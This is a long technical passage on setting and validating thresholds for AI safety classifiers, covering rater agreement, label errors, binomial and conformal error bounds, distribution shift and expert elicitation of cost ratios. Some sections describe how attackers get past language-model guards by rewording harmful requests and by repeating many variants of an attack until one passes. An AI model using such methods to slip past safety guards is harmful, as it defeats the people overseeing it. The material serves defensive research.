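A label is a measurement, made by a person who might have answered differently from a colleague. The simplest check is the share of items on which two raters agree, but this is misleading when harm is rare. Two raters who each call a random 1% of items harmful, without reading any of them, will agree 98% of the time. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha therefore correct for chance:

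$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected by chance}}{1 - \text{expected by chance}}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. By convention, an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. For ratings on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. An ICC below 0.40 counts as poor.

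Judgements about AI safety usually fall well short of these standards. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 31,980 ratings of 1,000 prompts and the images that AI models made from them, and found a reliability of 0.24. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for a set of conversations with 123 safety ratings each.

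Experts do not necessarily agree more often. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that those who rated model outputs agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If the experts approved about half the outputs, their agreement corrected for chance would be only 0.42 to 0.54.

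In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, using five-point scales. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about responses concerning ADHD (0.46 points).

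Some of the disagreement was clearly about standards, though an ICC can also be low simply because the items are alike, and deviations of about half a point are not dramatic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 for making the limits of AI clear, while another's average was 3.8. In interviews, the stricter one explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. The other was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

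A written policy could settle that question, but more raters would not. The operator has to decide which rule the classifier should enforce and then ask raters to apply it. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to come from the items themselves. Li and colleagues found the most disagreement about requests with medium to high levels of harm. If the classifier's scores roughly follow human judgement, these requests will tend to score near the threshold, and sampling by score band deliberately collects items there.

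### Majority votes and who should cast them

Majority vote is the usual way to handle disagreement, but it gives the same label to an exchange that all five raters call harmful and one that only three do. Keeping the individual ratings preserves this difference and lets the operator calculate the false positive rate under several rules. Suppose most raters call 1,000 flagged exchanges harmless, but two of the five call 200 of them harmful. The invented system's false positive rate is then 0.10% by majority vote and 0.08% if two votes are enough to label an exchange harmful.

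If the raters disagree about a fact, such as whether a set of instructions would work, it is reasonable to read three votes out of five as a 60% probability of harm and put it into the cost formula. If they disagree about values, 60% is the share of people who object, and the operator still has to decide how much an objection matters.

The rule for unclear cases can change the results more than the choice of classifier does. Tasawong and colleagues had four people label each AI response about Southeast Asian taboos, and gave some cases, including those without a majority, a third label, "sensitive". Existing guards can't output that label, so the researchers counted sensitive responses as harmful and sensitive prompts as safe. This raised the harmful share of responses from about 6% to more than a third. They also published results without the sensitive items, so readers can see the rule's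 effect.

Who should label depends on what the policy forbids. Whether an answer would help someone make a weapon is a question for specialists. Whether an image is degrading is partly a question for the people it depicts. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did, possibly because some categories of harmful images showed women more often. A panel of mostly male raters would have produced a different calibration set, and so a different threshold. Still, the identity of the raters explains less than one might expect. In Li and colleagues' data, raters' traits alone accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings, and features of the prompts for 27%. (Estimating what a missed attack would cost is a separate job, and needs a more structured panel.)

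### Label errors at low rates

Suppose 100,000 examples have the label "harmless", but 200 of them are harmful. A perfect classifier flags those 200 and nothing else, so its measured false positive rate is 0.2%. Nobody can use this set to check whether a classifier meets a target of 0.1%. Worse, an operator who raises the threshold until the measured rate reaches 0.1% will make the perfect classifier miss at least 100 harmful items.

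This is unlikely in a random sample of the invented system's traffic, where only 0.01% of exchanges are harmful. It is a danger when developers treat public collections as harmless without checking them. WildChat probably contains few true positives for a guard against weapons requests, so the problem is small in that case. But without careful labelling, the full version would be useless for a guard against harassment or sexual content.

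The opposite error, labelling harmless items as harmful, does more damage when harm is rare. If a reviewer labelled a full day of the invented system's traffic, found every harmful exchange and wrongly marked 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, the items labelled harmful would include 100 real cases and 1,000 mistakes. If those mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's scores, the system would flag about 91 of the 1,100, and its recall would appear to be 8% instead of the true 90%.

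Dobi and colleagues give the general formula. If θ is the true share of harmful items, *s* the share of harmful items that the labeller recognises, and *e* the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly marks, the measured share is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = s\,\theta + e\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - e}{s - e}$$

If *s* is 90%, *e* is 0.1% and the measured share is 0.19%, the true share is about 0.1%. But if *e* is really 0.15%, the true share is under 0.05%. The correction therefore only works if *e*, the labeller's false positive rate, is known very precisely, which takes many carefully checked harmless examples. Dobi and colleagues draw these from the same weighted sample as the main data, because errors may be more common on high-risk posts.

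A safeguard that takes less work is to get second opinions on the items where a mistake matters most, such as flagged exchanges labelled "harmless". But if reviewers recheck only cases where the label and the classifier disagree, every correction will favour the classifier. They should also recheck some cases where the two agree, without seeing the classifier's score.

### Labels made by models

Language models now do much of this labelling. At Pinterest, using them cut the cost per thousand labels by about 95%, which made daily measurement possible. Dobi and colleagues first compare the model's labels with majority votes of three human reviewers, then keep sending a random subsample to people. They also keep the labelling model separate from the models that enforce the rules.

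The separation matters because a labeller that misses the same harmful exchanges as the classifier will make the classifier's recall look higher than it is. Suppose the classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful exchanges and the labeller recognises 85 of them. If the labeller's mistakes are independent of the classifier's, it will recognise about 68 of the 80 that the classifier caught and 17 of the 20 that it missed. Measured recall is then 68/85, or 80%, which is correct. If the two models are closely related, the labeller might recognise all 80 that the classifier caught and only 5 that it missed, and measured recall would be 80/85, or 94%.

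*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an extreme case, a study by Shi and colleagues in which the harmless images were ones the guard had already passed as safe. The researchers also rewrote any prompt that caused a false positive on a clean image. Because the test set was built this way, the reported false positive rates of 0.0% to 0.4% are almost useless for estimating how often the guard would flag ordinary users.

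Using two labelling models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026), two models labelled each proposed action of an AI agent as one to execute, refuse or ask the user about, and the researchers settled disagreements. An error that both models made could pass unnoticed in the training data. The researchers checked the whole test set and report 92% human agreement. That is good for a three-way judgement, but an 8% disagreement rate is far too high for checking an error limit of 1 in 1,000.

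In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this circularity when they set a threshold for medical chatbots. Their benchmark uses a language model to count how many of 30 criteria an answer meets. To decide how many should be enough, they had physicians answer 285 cases and other physicians score the answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, and the team set the threshold at 10. The language model had no part in that choice, so its strictness did not affect the threshold.

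### Keeping the test separate

The invented system's operators chose a threshold of 0.70 to meet their error limit on a set of labelled examples. The false positive rate on those examples is within the limit by construction, so it isn't evidence that the threshold works. If the set happens to be missing a few difficult harmless exchanges, the threshold will be too low, and the operators can't detect this using the same set. They need labelled examples that they didn't use to choose the threshold, and the size of the limit determines how many.

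The same applies to any other choice made by comparing results. For each probe design, the Gemini researchers trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Another copy often did much better on the test data. If they had picked that copy and reported its test result, the result would have partly reflected luck.

Random splitting can put related examples in both the calibration set and the test set. About 759,000 conversations in WildChat-4.8M also appear in the earlier WildChat-1M, so a team that set a threshold on one release and tested it on the other would partly be testing on the data it had used to set the threshold. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* removed these duplicates and kept each user's conversations in a single split. Attacks need similar care, since one red-teamer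 may submit dozens of variants of a single trick.

The Gemini researchers chose thresholds on a validation set of harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then tested them on coding prompts. This shows whether a threshold still works when traffic changes, which is useful to know before launch. To check whether a threshold meets an error limit on current traffic, an operator needs a fresh sample of that traffic.

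If the operators adjust the threshold after a disappointing test result and test again on the same examples, those examples have become part of the calibration set. They can easily replace the harmless examples with each day's traffic, nearly all of which is harmless, but finding new attacks may take weeks of red-teaming. They should therefore save some attacks for the final test.

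## Setting a threshold to respect an error limit

An operator who can't defend a cost ratio can use the Neyman-Pearson criterion instead, limiting one kind of error and minimising the other. With α for the limit on the false positive rate, the operator chooses the threshold *t* that solves

$$\min_t\ \text{false negative rate}(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{false positive rate}(t) \le \alpha$$

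The solution is the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. The invented system's operators chose 0.70 this way, and Anthropic's target of refusing 0.1% of WildChat works similarly. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) puts the limit on whichever error is more serious. In cancer diagnosis, that error is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy.

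The false positive rate in the formula is the true rate over all future harmless traffic. Nobody can observe that rate, so operators have to estimate it from a labelled sample.

### Why the rate on the sample is not enough

Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets and set a limit of 5% on the error rate. In each one, they picked the lowest threshold that kept the error rate on the sample within the limit. Only about half of those thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error rate over several parts of the sample, did no better.

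The procedure fails so often because it lowers the threshold until the error rate in the sample reaches the limit. The true error rate is then about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

Suppose the invented system's operators had 10,000 harmless examples, and the threshold of 0.70 flagged 10 of them. The sample rate is exactly 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.17%. That would mean about 1,700 false positives a day instead of 1,000.

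### The exact binomial bound

The figure of 0.17% comes from the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. If a threshold flags *k* of *n* independent harmless examples, the upper bound is the rate *p* at which a result this good would have only a small chance δ of occurring:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \delta$$

With δ at 5%, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*. If the threshold flags nothing, the sum has a single term, (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To show that the rate is below α, the operator therefore needs

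$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

or 2,995 harmless examples for a limit of 0.1%. The minimum is roughly three divided by the limit:

| Limit | Examples needed if none is an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that this minimum applies however good the classifier is, because if the strictest threshold available from the sample can't meet the requirement, no looser one can.

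The minimum is enough only for a threshold whose true rate is far below the limit. One with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would flag nothing in 2,995 examples only 22% of the time. Larger samples leave room for some false positives:

| Harmless examples | Most false positives allowed | Rate on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% |

With 10,000 labelled harmless examples, the operators of the invented system could justify a threshold somewhere between 0.70 and 0.90, with recall between 90% and 60%. With 100,000, they could lower it to just above 0.70. Labelling more harmless traffic therefore lets them catch more harm without loosening the error limit.

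### Trying many thresholds

These figures apply to one threshold that the operators fixed in advance. If they try 100 thresholds, each bad one has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of them passes can be much higher. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With 100 thresholds, this lowers δ for each from 5% to 0.05% and raises the minimum number of harmless examples from 2,995 to about 7,600.

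Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids the need for a correction. The operators start with the strictest threshold, say 0.99, and test it at the full 5% level. If it passes, they test 0.98, then 0.97, and so on. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains why this works. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The minimum is 2,995 again, however many thresholds are in the sequence.

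The operators must choose the order before they look at the calibration data. A poor order doesn't invalidate the result, but the procedure may stop early and leave them with an unnecessarily strict threshold. Weights, unlike thresholds, have no natural order, so to compare five sets of weights, the operators could run one sequence for each set and give each sequence a fifth of the 5%. This raises the minimum to about 4,600.

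Tong and colleagues get the same result without a list of candidates. Their algorithm sorts the scores of harmless examples that the classifier didn't train on, then uses the binomial formula to pick the threshold from among them. With 10,000 examples and a limit of 0.1%, the system would flag anything that scores above the fifth-highest score.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the algorithm to account for harmful examples mislabelled as harmless. This gives a lower threshold that still keeps the error within the limit with high probability.

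### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general procedure. Its inputs are a finished classifier, a calibration set, a list of candidate settings, a limit α and an acceptable chance of failure δ.

1. For each candidate, start from the assumption that its true error rate is above α.
2. Calculate the p-value, which is the chance of calibration results at least this good if the true rate were exactly α. For false positives, this is the binomial sum above with *p* set to α.
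3. Reject the assumption if the p-value is small enough, using either the Bonferroni correction or a fixed order.
4. Return every candidate for which the assumption failed. If there are none, return nothing.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every candidate on the returned list has a true error rate of at most α. The guarantee therefore holds for whichever candidate the operator picks, even if they choose by comparing recall on the same data.

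A candidate can be a combination of numbers, such as the invented system's escalation threshold, weights and flagging threshold. It can also be tested against several limits at once. Its p-value is then the largest of the p-values for the separate limits. In one test on small photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues set two limits and a δ of 10%. Their procedure broke a limit in 10% of random splits of the data, so it was no more cautious than necessary in that test.

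In *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the open-source Python library MAPIE, extra assurance means leaving more answers undecided. A simulated judge scores answers for made-up content, and two thresholds divide them into "fine", "hallucinated" and "unsure". At least 80% of the answers called hallucinated should really be so. Thresholds that merely met the targets on the calibration set reached 80.6% on new data, a margin small enough to be luck, and left no answers undecided. The thresholds approved by the risk control procedure reached 87.3% but left 8% undecided.

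### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer examples. It takes a classifier, a calibration set, a limit α and a type of error, such as false positives, that never becomes more common as the threshold gets stricter.

1. For each threshold *t*, count the harmless calibration examples that it flags, *k*(*t*).
2. Add one, as if the next harmless item were certain to be a false positive, and divide by *n* + 1.
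3. Choose the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With a limit of 0.1%, this works with as few as 999 harmless examples, provided the threshold flags none of them. But the guarantee holds only on average over both the calibration data and the new item, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies. Some calibration sets produce thresholds with error rates above the limit, while others produce rates well below it.

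| | Learn then Test, fixed order | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| What stays within the limit | The true rate, for at least 95% of calibration sets | The average rate across calibration sets |
| Minimum harmless examples for a 0.1% limit | 2,995 | 999 |
| Chance of exceeding the limit at that minimum | At most 5% | About 37% |

More data doesn't reduce that 37% chance of exceeding the limit. With 9,999 examples, the method allows nine false positives, and the chance rises to about 46%. The excess gets smaller, though, because the true rate is usually closer to 0.1%.

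A guarantee that holds on average may be good enough for an operator who recalibrates every week, since the overshoots and undershoots will roughly cancel out over a year. It is a poor basis for a threshold that will stay in place for a long time. A method's name doesn't establish which guarantee it offers. For example, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses "CRC", the usual abbreviation of conformal risk control, for a fixed-order procedure with a high-probability guarantee.

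### ShiftGuard and the price of a small calibration set

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested how many of a classifier's answers a system can accept under an error limit when labels are scarce. The classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes and is right 92.9% of the time. The system uses a reliability score to accept each answer or abstain. The limit applies to the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

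Gogulapati compared five reliability scores, with up to 21 thresholds for each and calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. Treating every combination as a separate candidate gives 315, so the Bonferroni correction cut δ from 5% to about 0.016%. At that level, a threshold has to accept at least 171 calibration images with no errors to meet a 5% error limit. A single threshold fixed in advance would need only 59.

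The table shows the share of test images that the system could accept under the 5% limit. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the ten classes. Distance measures how far an image is from typical examples of its predicted class, in the classifier's internal representation.

| Reliability score | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
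| Entropy, top probability and distance combined | None approved | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | None approved | None approved | 62.0% |

The worse a score separates right answers from wrong ones, the more labels it needs before any threshold passes. The bounds were also very cautious. With 1,000 calibration images, the threshold chosen for entropy accepted 846, of which 15 (1.8%) were wrong. The corrected bound on the error rate was 4.0%, while an uncorrected one would have been about 2.7%. The error rate on the test images was 2.1%. Gogulapati suggests that testing fewer candidate thresholds or using a sequential test might have allowed the system to accept more images.

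ShiftGuard provides no evidence about shifted data because Gogulapati used only clean images from the same collection. Gogulapati warns readers not to take the name as a claim about shift. The code can corrupt images to simulate a change in conditions, but this run didn't use that feature.

### Results for language-model guards

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1% limit on false positives for three classifiers of phishing and spam emails. It compared thresholds tuned on validation data with thresholds from a conformal method calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails.

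| Classifier | False positive rate, tuned | Recall, tuned | False positive rate, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds stayed within the limit, but GPT-4o's recall became too low to be useful. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so no threshold could give it a false positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced more distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Bista and colleagues recommend rejecting a classifier if respecting the limit lowers its recall too much.

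They also repeated the BERT calibration with smaller samples, and the results show that a guarantee on the average false positive rate doesn't limit the rate from each calibration set. With 100 emails, the mean rate was 0.6%, but its standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points, so some calibration sets gave rates above 1%. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

Some guards give no score. For example, an operator can prompt a general-purpose language model to answer "block" or "allow", and many hosted models don't expose the probabilities behind the answer. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, therefore treat the prompt as the setting to choose. They set a limit on missed attacks and look for the prompt that lets through the most harmless items within that limit.

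Their first method generates 20 prompts, tests each with the exact binomial bound and a Bonferroni correction, and keeps the best one that passes. It found no acceptable prompt in 4 of 12 settings for prompt injection, an attack that gives a model instructions meant to override its own. Their second method rewrites prompts in response to earlier test results. This would normally invalidate the statistics, so the method limits the information that the rewriting model receives from the calibration set. Often the model receives only confirmation that a prompt passed, and the search stops when the allowance for more detailed answers runs out. This method found an acceptable prompt in all 12 settings.

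Every approved prompt stayed within its limit on test data. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the second method on 50 random splits of one data set, with δ at 10%. All 49 prompts approved for a 20% limit met it, as did all 50 approved for a 30% limit. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, so the method was stricter than it needed to be. These limits are loose for a safety system. Showing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence would require testing at least 299 attacks and missing none, even for a single prompt.

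A valid threshold can't make up for a poor score. *Taming Variability* (2025) replaced a fixed threshold on a language-model judge's score with one set by conformal risk control. This improved results, but changing the score improved them more.

### When future items differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples and future items are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The exact binomial bound also requires the examples to be independent.

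Bista and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating on legitimate emails from one collection and measuring false positives on another. With a limit of 1%, BERT's false positive rate was 2.1% in one direction, and GPT-4o's was 1.7% in the other. Claude stayed within the limit in both directions. The guarantee can therefore fail after a fairly ordinary change in where the emails come from, even when no one is trying to cause errors.

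They also show that the limit α becomes α + ε if the calibration and future distributions differ by ε in total variation, which is the largest possible difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. This is worrying when α is tiny. Suppose a new kind of harmless request grows to 1% of the invented system's traffic and the system flags a tenth of those requests. The false positive rate roughly doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, although the other 99% of the traffic is unchanged.

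Attackers threaten a limit on misses much more than a limit on false positives, because rewording harmful requests changes the recall but not the harmless traffic. A limit on misses assumes that future attacks resemble those in the calibration set, while attackers look for ones that don't. They can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 40 attempts succeeded.

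Jawad and colleagues simulated attackers who try up to 100 variants of the same attack. Against a prompt from an ordinary optimizer with no limit on misses, 80% of attacks got through within 40 attempts. Against the prompt approved for a 10% limit, no more than 7% got through in 100 attempts, but the test used only 30 starting attacks, so the true rate could be close to 20%. The approved prompt also blocked 42% of harmless items in the main test, which probably explains much of its resistance. The researchers don't extend their guarantee to repeated attempts.

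For rare harms, there may never be enough examples to show that a guard meets the error limit. If a guard catches all 50 known examples of some attack, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 5.8%. Even that bound is too low if the 50 are variants of a few tricks, because they aren't independent.

A classifier can also meet an overall error limit while having a much higher error rate for one group. For AI agents that call software tools, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives each type of field in a tool call its own threshold and limit, and pools the types that are too rare to calibrate separately. Separate limits require more labelled examples. To show with 95% confidence that ten groups of users all have false positive rates below 0.1%, an operator using the Bonferroni correction would need about 5,300 harmless examples from each group.

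For a limit on false positives, the best remedy is a fresh calibration set from recent traffic. Because almost all of that traffic is harmless, reviewers need to check only the few exchanges that the threshold flags. Operators who expect the mix of traffic to change can calibrate each kind of traffic separately, or give more weight to the calibration examples that best match current traffic. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the conformal method to data that aren't exchangeable.

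Another approach adjusts the threshold continually as outcomes arrive. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one such method, conformal decision theory, which controls the long-run error rate without assuming anything about the distribution. This approach suits false positives that reviewers can confirm quickly. It works less well for missed attacks, because the operator may never learn about them and because a good long-run average can include a disastrous week. Operators still need new red-teaming and limits on repeated attempts to defend against attackers.

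### The limit still needs its own reason

A guarantee of this kind justifies the threshold given the limit, but the limit itself needs a separate justification. Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, describe a guard for messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. They frame its design as minimising successful attacks while keeping the false alarm rate within a limit, which their table of notation lists as "typically 0.03". On the invented system's traffic, a 3% limit would allow about 30,000 false alarms a day, and proving that the guard stayed within 3% wouldn't make that number acceptable.

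The choice of limit can matter more than the statistics. In one of the settings that Jawad and colleagues tested, tightening the limit on missed attacks from 20% to 10% reduced the share of harmless items allowed through from 86% to 58%. The prompts for both limits passed the same kind of test, so choosing between them means deciding how many harmless items to block for each additional attack stopped, which is the cost ratio again.

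Operators also need a reason for their choice of confidence level. For a 0.1% error limit, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% would increase the minimum number of harmless examples from 2,995 to 4,603. An operator might reasonably use the larger sample if the threshold will stay in place for years.

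## Obtaining values from experts

An operator can use labelled traffic to measure how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, but not how much worse one kind is than the other. Nor can labelled examples reveal the severity of a harm that has never happened or the chance of an event that happens once in decades. Records of AI misuse are especially sparse. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) found little data on harm that researchers can link directly to AI systems. They give biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk.

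Expert elicitation uses specialists' numerical judgements to supply missing values, and it is common practice in the nuclear power industry. Without it, whoever happens to set the threshold determines how bad a false positive is assumed to be relative to a false negative.

### Facts and values

An expert's answer to "How many false blocks would you accept to stop one harmful answer?" depends on a fact and a value. The fact is how often a missed harmful exchange leads to an injury that a block would have prevented. Better evidence could correct an expert's estimate of this. The value is how many false blocks are as bad as one such injury, which no measurement can settle.

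An operator can ask about the two separately. Let *q* be the chance that a missed harmful exchange leads to a serious injury that a block would have prevented, and *v* the number of false blocks that are as bad as one serious injury. If such injuries are the only harm that matters, the cost ratio is

$$k = q \times v$$

If *q* is 1 in 1,000 and *v* is 100,000, the cost ratio is 100. If specialists think *q* could be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the ratio ranges from 10 to 1,000, and the threshold on calibrated scores falls from 9% to 0.1% as the ratio rises. Research could narrow the range for *q* but would not change *v*.

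Separating *q* and *v* also shows what people disagree about. Suppose two panel members both answer 100. One believes *q* is 1 in 100 and *v* is 10,000, and the other believes *q* is 1 in 10,000 and *v* is a million. If a study then found that *q* was 1 in 1,000, the first person's ratio would fall to 10 and the second's would rise to 1,000.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) restricts elicitation to scientific questions and excludes value judgements. A toxicologist knows better than most people whether a recipe for poison would work, but has no special authority to say how many students' unanswered questions are as bad as one poisoning. The students and the people who might be poisoned have a claim to be heard on that. An operator could therefore ask specialists for *q*, have them explain to a panel of users and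 members of the public what the injuries involve, and then ask the panel for *v*.

The operator's staff are a poor choice for either panel if they have a stake in the result. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) warns that such a stake can distort judgements even when nobody has an explicit conflict of interest.

### The IDEA protocol

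The IDEA protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity. The name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question, asks about anything unclear and gives a private estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's estimates, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the reasons and evidence behind them.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private estimate, which is final.
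4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the final estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to show whether everyone has read the question the same way and to let people test each other's arguments, not to produce agreement.

For a quantity, experts answer a question in four parts. The invented system's operators might ask: "Of every 10,000 harmful exchanges that the system misses, how many lead to a serious injury that a block would have prevented?" Each expert would then give:

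- the lowest plausible number
- the highest plausible number
- a best guess
- their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the true number lies between the lowest and the highest

Hemming and colleagues ask for the extremes first because this makes experts think about the evidence for unusual values, and people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as 0 and 10,000. Confidence below 50% would mean the expert thinks the truth is probably outside the range, which experts rarely believe. Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth part when they ask for the probability of a single event, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

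Suppose an expert gives a range of 4 to 50, a best guess of 10, and 70% confidence in the range. If a colleague gave a range with 90% confidence, the analyst has to convert both ranges to the same confidence level. A simple way is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the first range by 90/70. The lower end becomes 10 − 6 × 90/70, or about 2, and the upper end becomes 10 + 40 × 90/70, or about 61.

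The best guess needs care too, because Hemming and colleagues leave open whether it is a mean, a median or the most likely value. The cost formula requires a mean. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat best guesses as most likely values and fit a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities, if *a* and *b* are the limits of the curve and *m* is its most likely value, the mean is

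$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If 4 and 50 were absolute limits, the mean would be about 16 injuries per 10,000 missed exchanges, not 10. With *v* at 100,000, that would raise the cost ratio from 100 to 157 and lower the threshold from 0.99% to 0.63%.

Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for a group of experts to answer at most 20 to 30 questions. They also suggest holding back background data until the discussion, because experts may fix on any number they see.

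### Four ways to run a panel

IDEA borrows from older protocols, which Soares and colleagues compare for decisions about healthcare:

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | They see summaries of each other's answers between rounds | Answers converge, or the analyst averages them |
| Sheffield framework (SHELF) | They discuss their individual answers, usually in person | The group agrees on one answer |
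| Cooke's method | None required | The analyst weights experts by their results on test questions |
| IDEA | They discuss their answers between two private rounds | The analyst averages them, with or without weights |

In a Delphi study, nobody needs to know who gave which answer, so a junior employee can disagree with a director. But experts who can't talk to each other may never discover that they have understood a question differently. Researchers also have no settled definition of consensus, and have used anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids having to define it by stopping after a fixed number of rounds and averaging the experts' answers.

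SHELF begins with individual interviews of the experts. A trained facilitator then leads a group discussion of their differences. If the experts still can't agree, they consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. One study used SHELF to estimate patients' survival beyond the period covered by a trial of a new treatment for a blood cancer.

Cooke's method also asks experts questions whose answers the organisers already know. For a forecast of antibiotic resistance, the organisers asked ten such questions about resistance rates in earlier years. An expert's weight depends on how often the true values fell where the expert said they would and on how narrow the expert's ranges were. If narrowness didn't count, an expert could score well by always giving enormous ranges, which would tell the organisers very little.

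Using a named protocol doesn't guarantee a record of the experts' reasons. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which appraises treatments for England's health service. Expert opinion of some kind supplied 173 numbers in 23 of the submissions. Only four appraisals included details of the method, such as a questionnaire or a transcript.

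### Weighting experts by accuracy

The weights given to experts can change the threshold a great deal. Suppose one expert estimates 5 injuries per 10,000 missed exchanges and another estimates 40. A plain average gives 22.5. If the first expert did much better on the test questions and gets a weight of 0.8, the average falls to 12, and with *v* at 100,000 the threshold rises from 0.44% to 0.83%.

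The case for weighting experts by past performance is that accuracy seems to persist. Hemming and colleagues report results from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, in which past performance on similar questions identified the most valuable experts. They also cite a study of conservation experts in which nobody could tell beforehand who would be reliable. These results favour testing experts over trusting their seniority. They are weaker evidence for Cooke's method itself, because identifying good forecasters does not show that a weighted average beats an unweighted one.

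Weights from a short test are also noisy. Suppose two experts both give ranges with 80% confidence, but one is perfectly calibrated and the other's ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. On ten questions, the worse expert will get at least as many right as the better one about 22% of the time. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when the panel is small and there are few test questions.

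Good test questions about AI misuse are hard to find. An operator could ask experts what share of last month's flagged exchanges turned out to be harmful, but someone who knows the traffic well may know nothing about rare catastrophes. Test questions are impossible for *v* because nobody can know the correct answer.

### Five answers and one threshold

Suppose the invented system's operators ask five experts how many false blocks they would accept to stop one harmful answer, and the replies are 20, 50, 100, 200 and 1,000. The operators could combine them in several ways, and the threshold on calibrated scores, one divided by one plus the cost ratio, depends on which they choose:

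| Method | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 274 | 0.0036 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 115 | 0.0086 |
| Median | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Arithmetic mean of the five thresholds | 59 | 0.0166 |

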